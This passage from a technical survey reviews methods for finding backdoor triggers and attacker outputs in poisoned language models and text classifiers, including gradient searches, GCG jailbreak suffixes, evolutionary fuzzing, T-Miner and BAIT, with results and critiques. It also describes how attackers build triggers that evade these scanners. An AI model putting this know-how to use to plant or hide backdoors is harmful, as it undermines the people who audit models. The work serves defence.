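| Labelling names in a sentence | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.692 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a text | 0.905 | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.726 |

Shen and colleagues probably underestimated the swap search, because they limited it to the top-ranked token at each position, which is often not the best swap. Even with this limit, it came within two percentage points of DBS on the second task.

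In experiments on 40 models per task, lowering the temperature was essential to the method's accuracy, and raising it again gave a smaller improvement. The full method had an accuracy between 0.925 and 0.975. When the temperature was never lowered, accuracy fell to about 0.6, mostly because of false alarms. When the temperature could fall but not rise again, accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.90, and most of the errors were missed backdoors.

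Shen and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to remove backdoors from 60 models. They retrained each model on a tenth of its training data, after inserting the recovered trigger into a fifth of those examples and keeping the correct labels. The average success rate of the attacker's own trigger fell to 0.058. The paper's introduction gives the starting rate as 0.987, but the results for the three tasks average 0.978. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than two percentage points.

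This is good evidence that DBS had achieved working recovery, since a string unrelated to the backdoor should not help much in removing it. However, the paper reports no results for models retrained with a random string or no string, so some of the fall may come from the retraining itself. The procedure also uses a tenth of the training data, which a defender normally lacks.

The hardest case was SOS, the attack that trains a model to ignore fragments of the trigger. On 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, DBS had an accuracy of 0.875, and after backdoor removal the attack still succeeded at a rate of 0.256, down from 0.922. Shen and colleagues got this accuracy by setting the alarm threshold at a loss of 1, but they used 0.3 for the other two attacks. A defender who does not know which attack to expect would have to choose one threshold for all of them.

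### GBDA, PEZ and GCG

All three methods search for a string that produces a chosen output. None was originally designed as a scanner, so a defender who uses one for trigger inversion has to add many prompts, a list of suspected targets and a threshold for raising an alarm. The methods differ mainly in where they compute the gradient and how they get back to real tokens.

GBDA, like DBS, gives every token a score at every position and applies a softmax with a temperature. Before the softmax, it adds a random number to each score:

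$$\tilde{\pi}_j = \frac{\exp((\Theta_j + g_j)/T)}{\sum_{v}\exp((\Theta_v + g_v)/T)}$$

Here $\Theta_j$ is the score of token $j$, $T$ is the temperature, and $g_j$ is noise from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the probability that a token ranks first is exactly its softmax probability at temperature 1. If "table", "cf" and "the" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, "cf" ranks first in about 24% of draws, however low the temperature is. The noise therefore gives GBDA some of the exploration that DBS gets by raising the temperature.

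The result is a probability for every token at every position. Guo and colleagues draw strings from these probabilities and test them until one works, because a low loss for the mixture does not guarantee that every string will succeed. They designed the method to alter individual texts and added penalties that keep the altered text fluent and close to its original meaning. It cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. Scanning is harder because one string has to work on all the texts, which may be part of the reason that GBDA did so much worse than PICCOLO in Liu and colleagues' tests.

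PEZ comes from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), which uses it to find prompts made of real tokens. It keeps an adjustable vector for each position. In every round, it computes the gradient at the token embedding nearest to each vector, then uses that gradient to update the adjustable vector. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes it as a version of projected gradient descent, a standard way to optimise under constraints. PEZ never evaluates the model on a mixture of tokens, so it avoids the undefined behaviour of models between tokens. But small steps may leave the nearest token unchanged for many rounds, and when the token does change, the gradient from the old one gives little information about the new one. Maloyan and colleagues describe both GBDA and PEZ as methods for finding triggers in language models.

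GCG, or greedy coordinate gradient, dispenses with mixtures. It is a descendant of the swap search, and researchers use it mostly to find suffixes that make chat models give forbidden answers. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) sets out a round of the search:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current string and use it to shortlist the $K$ most promising replacement tokens for each position.
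2. Make $B$ new strings, each by changing one random position to a random token from its shortlist.
3. Run the model on all $B$ strings and keep the one with the lowest true loss.

The experiments in *Talking Nonsense* (2024) use strings of 20 tokens, set $K$ and $B$ to 256, and run for 1,000 rounds. Each round has 5,120 shortlisted swaps, of which GCG tests 5%. The large shortlist makes it less likely that a bad estimate will exclude the right token. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) goes further and replaces the gradient with a prediction from a small learned model, which is possible because the final choice still depends on the true loss.

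GCG always works with a real string, so it avoids meaningless mixtures of tokens. But like HotFlip, it can get stuck when two tokens in the trigger must change at once. Researchers have not settled on a successor to these methods. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still chooses among GCG, modifications of it and PEZ.

### What the tests on classifiers took for granted

The results of PICCOLO and DBS depend on a short list of possible targets. The models that labelled names had only four or six types of name, but DBS still needed a shortcut. It ran a brief search for every pair of original and target labels, then continued with only the two most promising.

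The defender also knew what kinds of trigger to expect. TrojAI's triggers were characters, words or phrases inserted into the text, and some worked only in certain places, such as the first half of the input. Shen and colleagues ran DBS once for each combination of settings in a round and reported a backdoor if any run succeeded. They used a quarter of each training set to choose the detection threshold, so DBS did need some models already known to be clean or backdoored, though only for that purpose.

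PICCOLO did worse on longer triggers. In the fifth round it found 96% of the backdoors with single-character triggers, 83% of those with words and 68% of those with phrases or sentences. It missed most of the 19 models whose trigger was a sentence of more than 30 words about civilisations and full stops. DBS always reconstructs ten tokens, so for longer triggers it relies on part of the trigger being enough to activate the backdoor, which SOS prevents.

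PICCOLO's word list also limits which triggers it can find. Liu and colleagues trained 80 models with triggers from a list of 14,000 words, all of them missing from PICCOLO's usual 7,000. PICCOLO found 58% of these backdoors with its usual list and 83% with the longer one. It did about as well with 21,000 words, the most that fit in their graphics processor's memory. Attackers can also choose names, misspellings or random characters, and no word list can include them all. PICCOLO can use tokens instead of words, but this produces more false alarms.

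About half the models in these tests were backdoored, so accuracy overstates how useful the scanners would be in practice. In the sixth round, PICCOLO found 89% of the backdoored models and flagged 7.5% of the clean ones. If one in a hundred models in a public repository had a backdoor, only about one in nine flagged models would be backdoored at these rates. A user could check the flagged models that came with a working string, but a string like "tomatoes" would pass that check on a clean model too.

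All the models were also small by current standards and belonged to a few families, mostly BERT, its variants and GPT-2. Reese and colleagues report that adapting a detection method from one domain of AI to another took the TrojAI teams significant work, even when the idea stayed the same. Other researchers have since tried PICCOLO and DBS on models outside the programme. Neither scanner can scan a chat model without a list of suspected targets.

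## Searching without gradients: fuzzing, evolution and generated candidates

Computing gradients requires white-box access. A scanner that only submits candidate strings and reads the replies can also examine a model behind a company's interface or one delivered as a sealed program. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the sealed-program case for image classifiers.

A search without gradients tests only real text, so it can't end on a mixture of tokens that nobody could type. The candidates can also be fluent phrases supplied by a word list or another language model, whereas swaps guided by gradients tend to produce strings like "zoning tapping fiennes".

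The drawback is that these methods need many tests. One gradient computation roughly ranks all 450,000 single-token swaps in a three-token string, whereas a defender without gradients has to test a swap to learn its effect.

### A search loop and its score

Fuzzing comes from software testing. The tester starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds, changes them at random, runs the program on the results, and keeps any input that produces interesting behavior as a seed for the next round. In a trigger search, the inputs are candidate strings, and the interesting ones move the model towards the target. Evolutionary search works on a population of candidates and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It also adds crossover, which joins part of one candidate to part of another.

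For a film-review classifier with "negative" as the suspected target, one version of the loop would run as follows:

1. Draw 100 short strings from a word list.
2. Insert each string into 20 positive reviews, run the classifier, and average the probability of "negative".
3. Carry the ten fittest strings over unchanged.
4. Fill the other 90 places with offspring. For each parent, draw five strings at random and take the fittest. Join the front of one parent to the back of the other, and sometimes replace, add or delete a word.
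5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a string flips more than 90% of the reviews or the budget runs out.

Each round takes 2,000 model runs, so a hundred rounds take 200,000. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) uses a similar loop for attack, also keeping the fittest candidates and choosing parents by small contests. It picks rare words to plant as triggers in image generators. This is easier than the defender's task of finding a trigger someone else chose, because the attacker can plant any word that scores well.

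The search depends heavily on the score. Suppose the planted trigger is "cf mb" and each of its tokens alone has a slight effect, which is the same for all 20 reviews.

| Candidate | Probability of "negative" | Attack success rate | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "table river" | 0.02 | 0% | 0.008 |
| "cf river" | 0.20 | 0% | 0.047 |
| "table mb" | 0.15 | 0% | 0.029 |
| "cf mb" | 0.99 | 100% | 0.993 |

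By attack success rate, the three incomplete candidates are equally useless, and the search has no reason to keep "cf river". Popovic and colleagues point out the same problem in images, where a small improvement to a trigger rarely flips any label. Their remedy is the smoothed rate in the last column:

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\delta_i}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of test inputs, and $\delta_i$ is the probability of the target class on input $i$ minus the highest probability of any other class. The constant $\lambda$, which is 5 in the example, sets how sharply the score rises as the target becomes the most probable class. With this score, "cf river" and "table mb" both survive, and crossover can join them into the trigger.

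*DeBackdoor* keeps a single candidate trigger and changes it at random. It accepts every improvement. It also accepts some changes for the worse, but less and less often as the search goes on. This procedure, called simulated annealing, can escape dead ends that would trap a search that accepted only improvements. On models from an earlier Trojan Detection Challenge, *DeBackdoor* perfectly separated backdoored image classifiers from clean ones in every setting except handwritten digits with patch triggers, where the ROC-AUC was 0.9. Some of those patches were large enough to change the digit itself, so clean models had strong "triggers" too.

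The method still needs class probabilities, and the defender must specify the trigger's general form in advance, such as a patch or a warp. For text, that would mean choosing a length and a position.

### Growing the trigger one token at a time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, start from a list of single tokens and lengthen the best ones step by step. In their later CSO-LLM, they score all single tokens for a suspected class, keep the best $N$, add one more token to each in every possible order, and keep the best $N$ again. They repeat this until an extra token no longer improves the best score by at least a set proportion.

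This takes far less computation than trying everything, but still a lot. Keeping 20 candidates and trying all 58,000 tokens before and after each would mean scoring 2.3 million two-token strings on every test prompt, for every suspected class. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it isn't black-box. The 2025 version compares each candidate's internal activations with those of clean examples from the target class, to rank lower the words that simply belong to that class.

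*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the same search to backdoors that make a model write far more than needed, which raises the user's bill. The scanner scores each candidate based on how much it lengthens replies, and raises an alarm if the best one adds more than a threshold. Length suits this search because it can increase gradually, though it would take an experiment to find out whether half a trigger lengthens replies at all. The method chooses its settings by fine-tuning copies of the suspect model into clean and poisoned variants, so it also needs the weights.

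### T-Miner: a generator that rewrites one class as another

A defender can also train a second model to produce the candidates. *DeepInspect* did this for image classifiers, and *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to text. T-Miner's generator rewrites a text from one class so that the suspect classifier assigns it to another, while changing as little as possible. If the classifier has a backdoor, inserting the trigger is an easy way to change the class with few edits.

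The generator needs no real text. It trains on random strings of 15 words from the classifier's vocabulary, 100,000 for a first phase without the classifier and 5,000 that the classifier has labelled. It minimises

$$L = L_R + 0.5\,L_C + 0.03\,L_{div}$$

The term $L_R$ penalises changes to the text, and $L_C$ penalises failure to reach the target class. With these two terms alone, the generator could reach the target class by changing each input differently. A trigger should work on every input, so $L_{div}$ penalises variety in the words added across a batch. When Azizi and colleagues removed $L_{div}$, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

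After training the generator, T-Miner collects the words it adds to 1,000 new strings. T-Miner also tries the next most likely words in each position, since one wrong word can make a phrase fail. It keeps only the phrases that change the class of at least 60% of the test strings. It reports a backdoor if any of these phrases lies far from the others, and from random phrases of the same class, in the classifier's last hidden layer.

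T-Miner flagged all 240 backdoored classifiers and three of 240 clean ones. The paper reports 98.75% accuracy, but these counts give 99.4%. All three false alarms were restaurant-review models, in which phrases like "delicious gem phenomenal" acted much like a trigger.

T-Miner mostly recovered only part of triggers longer than one word. It found every one-word trigger, but it recovered the whole phrase in only 16 of 60 models with two-word triggers, two of 60 with three-word triggers, and none of 60 with four-word triggers. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it found "stuffed" and combined it with other words into "goto stuffed wonderful", which flipped the classification of 98% of the test strings. That was enough to detect the backdoor, but a filter for that phrase would not catch the attacker's trigger.

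An attacker can exploit the generator's dependence on unusual words. Azizi and colleagues built triggers from the most common words in the training data, and T-Miner missed 25 of the 150 models backdoored this way. In 63 of the 125 it detected, it flagged some other phrase and recovered none of the trigger words.

T-Miner generates text to produce its candidates, but it trains the generator with gradients passed back through the classifier. To make this possible, the generator outputs a weighted mixture of words, as in PICCOLO and DBS. The classifiers were also tiny by current standards, mostly older recurrent networks with vocabularies of about 9,000 to 20,000 words.

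### Letting the model complete its own trigger

All these methods need a suspected target. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that works without one on Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters. It relies on the high probabilities that a poisoned model assigns to text it has memorised. For example, one trigger was "The books have been translated into 64 languages", and its target was a fixed line about Arbroath railway station. If the model starts from "The books", it completes the trigger and continues to the target, giving nearly every token a probability close to 1.

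The search has to find an opening that sets this off. It gives the suspect model and a clean Llama 2 an empty prompt, compares their next-token probabilities, and keeps the 600 tokens whose probability rises most from the clean model to the suspect one. This removes 98% of the vocabulary, including some trigger tokens, but each poisoned model had several triggers, and the strongest remained.

In the greedy version, the framework puts each of the 600 tokens after each of four context tokens and lets the model continue for 16 tokens, choosing the most likely token at each step. The context matters because neither "The" nor "books" alone leads to the trigger. The beam search version tracks 32 continuations at a time and needs no context tokens. Both versions flag a sequence if at least five consecutive tokens have probabilities above 0.9 for greedy decoding or 0.975 for beam search. Bhasin and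 colleagues preferred this test to the probability of the whole sequence, which depends too much on length.

Clean text can also be highly predictable, so most of the sequences the search flags are false positives. Greedy decoding flagged between 69 and 174 sequences in each of seven poisoned models. A verification step then changes capital letters, inserts special characters or adds a phrase such as "Be concise", and checks how this affects the output. The paper contradicts itself about whether a planted trigger should still work when extra text follows it.

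On 12 test models, half of them backdoored, greedy decoding reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0 and beam search 0.97. Six models of each kind make only 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and ranking a single pair wrongly lowers the score to 0.97, so the difference between the versions means little. The perfect score isn't strong evidence either. All the triggers shown are phrases or sentences of at least four words, each with a fixed reply, which suits a search for long runs of confident predictions, whereas a trigger like "cf" is too short to give the model anything to complete.

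Bhasin and colleagues call the method black-box, but it needs token probabilities, the tokenizer and a clean relative of the suspect model. The filtering step would not work with an interface that reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, as OpenAI's did in the BAIT experiments. The search also does not work on preference-poisoned models, whose harmful replies have no fixed wording. The paper suggests replacing the decoding step with evolutionary search but does not try it.

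### Patronus and its repeated rounds

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scans encoders, which turn text into vectors and which users then train further for their own tasks. The attacker doesn't know those tasks, so the backdoor has no target label. Instead, it maps every text that contains the trigger to roughly the same vector.

The search uses this to score candidates. In a backdoored BERT model, different texts with the same trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between a text with the trigger and the same text without it was 0.08. In a clean model, these similarities were 0.65 and 0.97, respectively. Patronus accepts a candidate if the similarity among texts that contain it is above 0.9 and their similarity to the same texts without it is below 0.4.

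Patronus searches with gradients and has little to do with fuzzing, although Zhao and colleagues call its procedure a fuzzy search. It chooses each replacement word with HotFlip's gradient estimate, so it needs the model's weights. It looks for eight triggers at a time, removes those it has found from the vocabulary, and starts again. This repetition could help any search, because attackers often plant several triggers and the easy ones keep a search from finding the rest. Against one attack with single-token triggers, two rounds found 90% of the triggers and five rounds found all of them. With whole words as triggers, recall in the hardest setting rose from 58% to 77%.

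Patronus tested 15 encoders. With a search that stopped at the first trigger it found, it flagged 435 of 436 backdoored versions and none of the 15 clean models. The attackers had planted only 52.5% of the triggers it flagged in backdoored models. Zhao and colleagues attribute the others to side effects of planting several triggers at once.

### Asking a language model for candidates

A language model can propose a whole phrase, or a rule such as "write it in biblical style", in a single step. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B to propose triggers for a much smaller BERT classifier. The large model reads training examples with the suspected target label and describes any odd pattern in them. It then applies the pattern to examples with other labels and receives the classifier's loss on the target label as a reward. Only the large model's prompt changes between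 rounds, while its weights stay fixed.

In the paper's worked example, the large model receives the review "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one" and picks out the "cf". It inserts "cf" into another review, and the classifier's two output scores change from 2.528 and −2.87 to −2.701 and 3.044. If these are logits, the probability of the target rises from 0.5% to 99.7%. The exchange used 3,607 tokens.

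In this example, the large model read text that already contained the trigger, so BadLLM-TG is not a scanner in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender has the poisoned training set, in which a fifth of the examples carried the trigger, and their method finds the target label by monitoring a classifier as it trains on that set. To remove the backdoor, they retrain the classifier on the full data set plus a copy in which the large model has inserted the trigger without changing the labels.

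Their abstract reports that this cuts the attack success rate by 76.2% on average, over three data sets and four attacks. In the results, the average rate falls from 93.29% to 14.29%, a drop of 79 percentage points. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, but on film reviews with a grammatical trigger it fell from 90.6% to 70.3%. The feedback seems to matter, since leaving out the repeated refinement raised the attack success rate by 20 to 92 points in a test on one data set.

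Without the training data, the proposer has to guess. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) asks the suspect model itself for possible triggers, using a prompt that describes what a backdoor is and names the suspected behaviour, which in one version is writing gibberish. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), audits that see only a model's outputs now typically rely on a second, trusted language model. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions the suspect model until the agent has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The experiments repeat this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

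Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, use only the suspect model and its text output. They send the model an ordinary prompt and feed each reply back as the next prompt for up to ten steps, expecting the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data. They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Only 19.2% of the chains activated a backdoor, but five of the six models had at least one chain that did. Repeating the same prompt activated a backdoor in one of 120 attempts.

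This is a good result for such a simple method, but the test conditions were favorable. Each model had backdoors from 11 categories of attack, so a chain had many triggers it could find, and the targets were explicit malicious strings that a keyword check could detect. The sixth model never responded, so running more chains on it might not have helped.

### The number of queries and the flat score

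The methods differ enormously in the work they require, and the cheap ones generally have some other advantage over an ordinary defender.

| Method | What the defender needs | Work for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Popovic and colleagues | Class probabilities | At least 320,000 runs per suspected class (10,000 steps on 32 images) |
| Azizi and colleagues | Weights | 14 minutes, plus 57 minutes once for each vocabulary |
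| Bhasin and colleagues, greedy version | Token probabilities and a clean relative | 2,400 continuations of 16 tokens, then verification |
| Zhao and colleagues, beam search | Weights | About an hour for five rounds in the slower settings |
| Zhang and colleagues | The poisoned training set | A few thousand tokens in the worked example, plus retraining |
| Hasan and Hossain | Text replies and a way to recognise the target | Up to 200 queries |

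The 320,000 runs took about a minute on small image classifiers, but they would take a lot of compute on a chat model. They are also enough only if the score rises as the search gets closer to the trigger. If the score stays flat until all three tokens of a trigger are in place, annealing becomes a random search. With a list of 58,000 tokens, its 10,000 steps would have about one chance in 20 billion of hitting the trigger. Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that annealing eventually reaches the best solution, but the proofs don't establish how long that takes. The token-by-token search of Li and colleagues would stop even sooner. No two-token string would beat the best single token, so its stopping rule would end the search at length one.

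Attackers can build such triggers. Hasan and Hossain describe a 2024 attack by Huang and colleagues that puts separate trigger words in different parts of the prompt. The backdoor activates only when all of them are present, and the attack reached a 100% success rate on one data set with about 3% of the training data poisoned. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, one model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request. The paper's method generated prompts about playing an archaic character, which are similar in theme, but none of them activated the backdoor. A search that used only the replies would have scored those prompts at zero, so token probabilities are worth using where the interface provides them.

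Generated candidates partly avoid the problem, because a proposer that guesses the whole phrase doesn't need partial matches to score higher. How often it guesses right depends on which trigger the attacker chose. A language model might well propose "DEPLOYMENT", but it is much less likely to propose "SpyL4bb", one of the planted triggers that Bhasin and colleagues used to test their verification step.

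## Recovering the attacker's output when the target is unknown

PICCOLO and DBS don't need to know the target because they try every label in turn, but a chat model has no list of labels to try. In *BAIT*, Shen and colleagues describe a backdoored model that answers a question about an election with "Micheal! He is the best!", a reply of seven tokens. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$, possible replies of that length, which is too many to run a separate trigger search for each.

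A defender can guess some targets, such as a command that deletes files, but not an attacker's slogan or web address.

### Searching for the trigger and the target together

Shen and colleagues first tried to find the trigger and the attacker's output at once. A backdoored model gives the same reply to every prompt that contains the trigger, so the search can look for a string that makes the model's replies to different prompts agree, whatever those replies are.

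It builds up the reply in phases, one token per phase. In the first phase, it adjusts a candidate trigger $z$ until the model's probabilities for the first reply token are as similar as possible across the clean prompts. It then fixes the token with the highest average probability as the first token of the target and moves on to the second. In phase $t$, the search minimises

$$L_t(z) = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{KL}\left(P_i \,\|\, P_j\right) - \sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \log P(\hat a_k \mid x_i \oplus z, \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{k-1})$$

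Here $P_i$ is the model's probability distribution for reply token $t$ after prompt $x_i$ with the candidate inserted, and $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{t-1}$ are the target tokens fixed so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The second sum penalises changes to the trigger that make the model stop producing the earlier tokens.

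Shen and colleagues tested this on a Llama-2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence that called animal cruelty acceptable. GCG, PEZ, DBS and the swap search of Wallace and colleagues each ran for ten phases of 100 rounds. The loss fluctuated, especially between phases, and ended near 4.5 for all four methods, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target. According to the paper, the searches probably failed because each extra target token makes the loss surface more rugged, until the gradients are no longer useful.

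A larger test on 122 models also included GBDA. The five methods had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61, not much better than guessing. On almost every model, none of the recovered triggers produced the recovered target verbatim, so Shen and colleagues had to count partial resemblance as success.

A better optimiser might not have helped much. Chat models follow instructions, so "Reply only with OK" makes a clean model give the same reply to almost any prompt. A search that rewards matching replies across prompts would accept that string as a trigger.

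### Why one part of the target leads to the next

BAIT searches only for the target, not the trigger. It relies on a side effect of how language models learn.

Suppose an attacker poisons 100 of 10,000 training examples, giving each one the reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The model learns to predict each token of a reply from the prompt and the reply so far. Clean replies almost never begin with "We have kidnapped", so in this training data those words predict "you" about as reliably as the trigger does. If a defender gives the model a clean prompt and starts the reply with "We have kidnapped", the model will probably continue with the rest of the target. A classifier's target is a single label, so a defender can't supply the start of it to recover the rest.

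The paper's theorem puts a lower bound on this effect. Let $a_1, \dots, a_m$ be the tokens of the target, and let $Q(t)$ be the average probability, over the training prompts, that the model produces $a_t$ after $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$. Then for every $t$ from 2 to $m$,

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{N-1}}$$

The sign $\gtrsim$ means "at least, approximately". The values in the table are for a backdoored Llama-3-8B model.

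| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | Poison rate, the share of training examples that contain the trigger | 0.01 |
| $\alpha$ | Average probability of the whole target when the prompt contains the trigger | 0.8 |
| $\beta$ | Average probability of the correct reply to a clean training prompt | 0.15 |
| $m$ | Length of the reply in tokens | 10 |
| $N$ | Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 128,257 |

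For the last token, $t = 10$, the numerator is $0.01 \times 0.8^2 = 0.0064$. The first term of the denominator is $0.01 \times 0.8^{0.9} = 0.00818$, and the second is about 0.0000013. The bound is therefore $0.0064 / 0.00818$, or about 0.78. For the second token, the bound is 0.94. Because both bounds are above one half, no other token can have a higher average probability. A defender who knows the first token can then recover the rest by taking the most likely token at each step.

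Replies that begin like the target can come from poisoned or clean examples, and the denominator adds the two contributions. Clean examples contribute almost nothing, so such a reply almost certainly comes from a poisoned example. Without the clean term, the bound simplifies to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, which doesn't contain the poison rate. In theory, then, an attacker gains little by poisoning fewer examples, provided the backdoor still works.

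The theorem depends on some simplifications. It gives every token in a reply the same probability, which is only roughly right. For clean replies in a Llama-2-7B model, the assumed probability is 0.81, while the measured averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The theorem also assumes that the target's first token is as rare at the start of a clean reply as any other wrong token, about one in 740,000. The target here starts with "We", which is far more common. If 1% of clean replies began with "We", the bound for the second token would drop from 0.94 to 0.46. The bounds for later tokens should drop much less, because hardly any clean reply continues with "have kidnapped".

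A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the trigger is present with probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of the prompt, when a given prompt either contains the trigger or doesn't. A model that had learned this distinction perfectly would not continue the target on a clean prompt, even after "We have kidnapped". The theorem therefore can't guarantee that the effect will appear, and measurements are better evidence for it than the proof.

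Shen and colleagues measured the probability of the next target token in four backdoored models by appending the beginning of the target to training prompts. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, this probability closely matched the bound. In the Llama-3-8B model, the gap between them grew at later tokens. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real values can fall below the bound.

### Trying every first token

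Since the rest of the target follows from its first token, a defender only has to search for that token. BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary in turn and does the following:

1. Append the token to each of 20 clean prompts, as the start of the reply.
2. Run the model and average its next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$. It is low when one token dominates and high when many tokens are about equally likely.
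4. If $H$ is 1 or more, give up on this first token. If $H$ is 0.5 or less, add the most likely token to the reply. If $H$ is in between, try each of the five most likely tokens and add the one after which the model is most confident about the following token.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the reply has 20 tokens or the model ends it.

Each finished reply $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_n$ then gets a score, the average probability of its tokens after the first:

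$$\text{Q-SCORE} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} \bar P(\hat a_t \mid \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{t-1})$$

The bar stands for the average over the 20 prompts. (The paper's formulas divide by $n$, but its reported scores of up to 0.999 are possible only with $n-1$.) If the best reply scores above 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor and gives that reply as the reconstructed target.

Averaging over prompts separates a target from an ordinary reply. After the word "Click", a clean model might write about national parks for one prompt and give a recipe for another, so no single continuation has a high average probability. A backdoored model whose target begins with "Click" gives the same continuation each time.

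The look-ahead in step 4 compensates for the small number of prompts. One test model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over the 20 prompts was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". A search that always took the most likely token therefore produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. The 20 prompts were an unlucky sample. The average probability of "have" settled at 0.68 with 300 or more prompts, but ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 in random groups of 20.

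BAIT avoids this mistake by checking one token further. After "We are", the most likely next word is "looking", with a probability of 0.17. After "We have", it is "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chooses "have", and the remaining tokens follow easily. (The paper gives the entropy after "We" as 0.65. With "are" at 0.26 and nothing else above 0.17, it would have to be at least 0.75 even with base-10 logarithms, which would still call for the look-ahead.)

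The look-ahead was essential. In tests on two sets of ten models, half of them backdoored, always taking the most likely token gave ROC-AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.0, and looking ahead only when entropy was moderate did equally well in about a fifth of the time. The exact settings mattered less. Shen and colleagues scanned backdoored models 50 times with randomly chosen settings, and 47 of the scans scored above 0.9.

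### Results on 153 models

Most of the test models were backdoored with the attack by Huang and colleagues that requires two triggers in different parts of the prompt. In these models, the triggers were two short sentences, one in the user's message and the other in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Such a pair is very hard to search for, but BAIT does not need to find it.

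| Models | Number | Errors at the 0.9 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part triggers, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 110 | One backdoor missed, one clean model flagged |
| Models from TrojAI | 12 | None |
| Two-part triggers, larger models | 20 | None |
| Four other attacks | 8 | None |
| OpenAI models | 3, all backdoored | None |

The paper's headline figure, an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, covers the 122 models in the first two rows. It may not be a ROC-AUC in the usual sense. BAIT's result always equals the average of the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of clean models it passed. Shen and colleagues therefore probably calculated it from yes-or-no verdicts, although the paper describes using the scores. The same seems true of most results for the five trigger searches, so their ROC-AUC of 0.61 depends partly on the choice of threshold. The gap is still large, and BAIT also recovered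 the attacker's text more accurately. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with that text, its reconstructions averaged over 0.8, while the best of the other methods reached about 0.2.

The four other attacks are useful because they plant backdoors in different ways. One edits the weights directly, and another targets models that act as agents. The backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and their clean counterparts between 0.23 and 0.57. A threshold of 0.75 would have separated these eight models just as well, and it could also catch weaker backdoors that score lower. But one clean model elsewhere in the tests scored above 0.9, so lowering the threshold may well produce more false alarms.

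Shen and colleagues backdoored the OpenAI models through the company's own fine-tuning service, using 200 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned. They took their list of first tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary. BAIT gave all three backdoored models scores above 0.99. It recovered the exact target for two of them, a line inviting the user to click on a malicious link and a command that deletes a news database. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!". The reconstruction contains five of the seven tokens but means something quite different, so a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate text. Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the threshold.

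These results are strong, but Shen and colleagues trained nearly all the models themselves. The exceptions include the 12 models from TrojAI, where BAIT took first place. Bullwinkel and colleagues have since tested BAIT on other models. Shen and colleagues have published their code with a set of 91 models, so others can repeat at least part of the evaluation.

A successful scan gives the user the target but not the trigger. The target is often more useful, since anyone who reads "We have kidnapped you" can see that something is wrong with the model. A target that a clean model might also produce is harder to judge. In one test, the trigger made a translation model refuse to translate, and BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that". The score of 0.944 was the only sign that this was more than an ordinary refusal. In principle, a defender could use the recovered text to search for the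 trigger with a method such as GCG, but that search would be as difficult as it always was.

### Targets that change their wording

BAIT assumes the target is the same, or nearly the same, text every time. If the attacker uses many versions of it, each token predicts the next less reliably and the score should fall.

Shen and colleagues tested this with 10 or 20 paraphrases of "Micheal! He is the best!" in four Llama-2-7B models. They counted the attack as successful if the reply contained both the name and a compliment.

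| Poison rate | Paraphrases | Attack success rate | Q-SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.54 | 0.835 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.49 | 0.528 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.92 | 0.949 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.91 | 0.943 |

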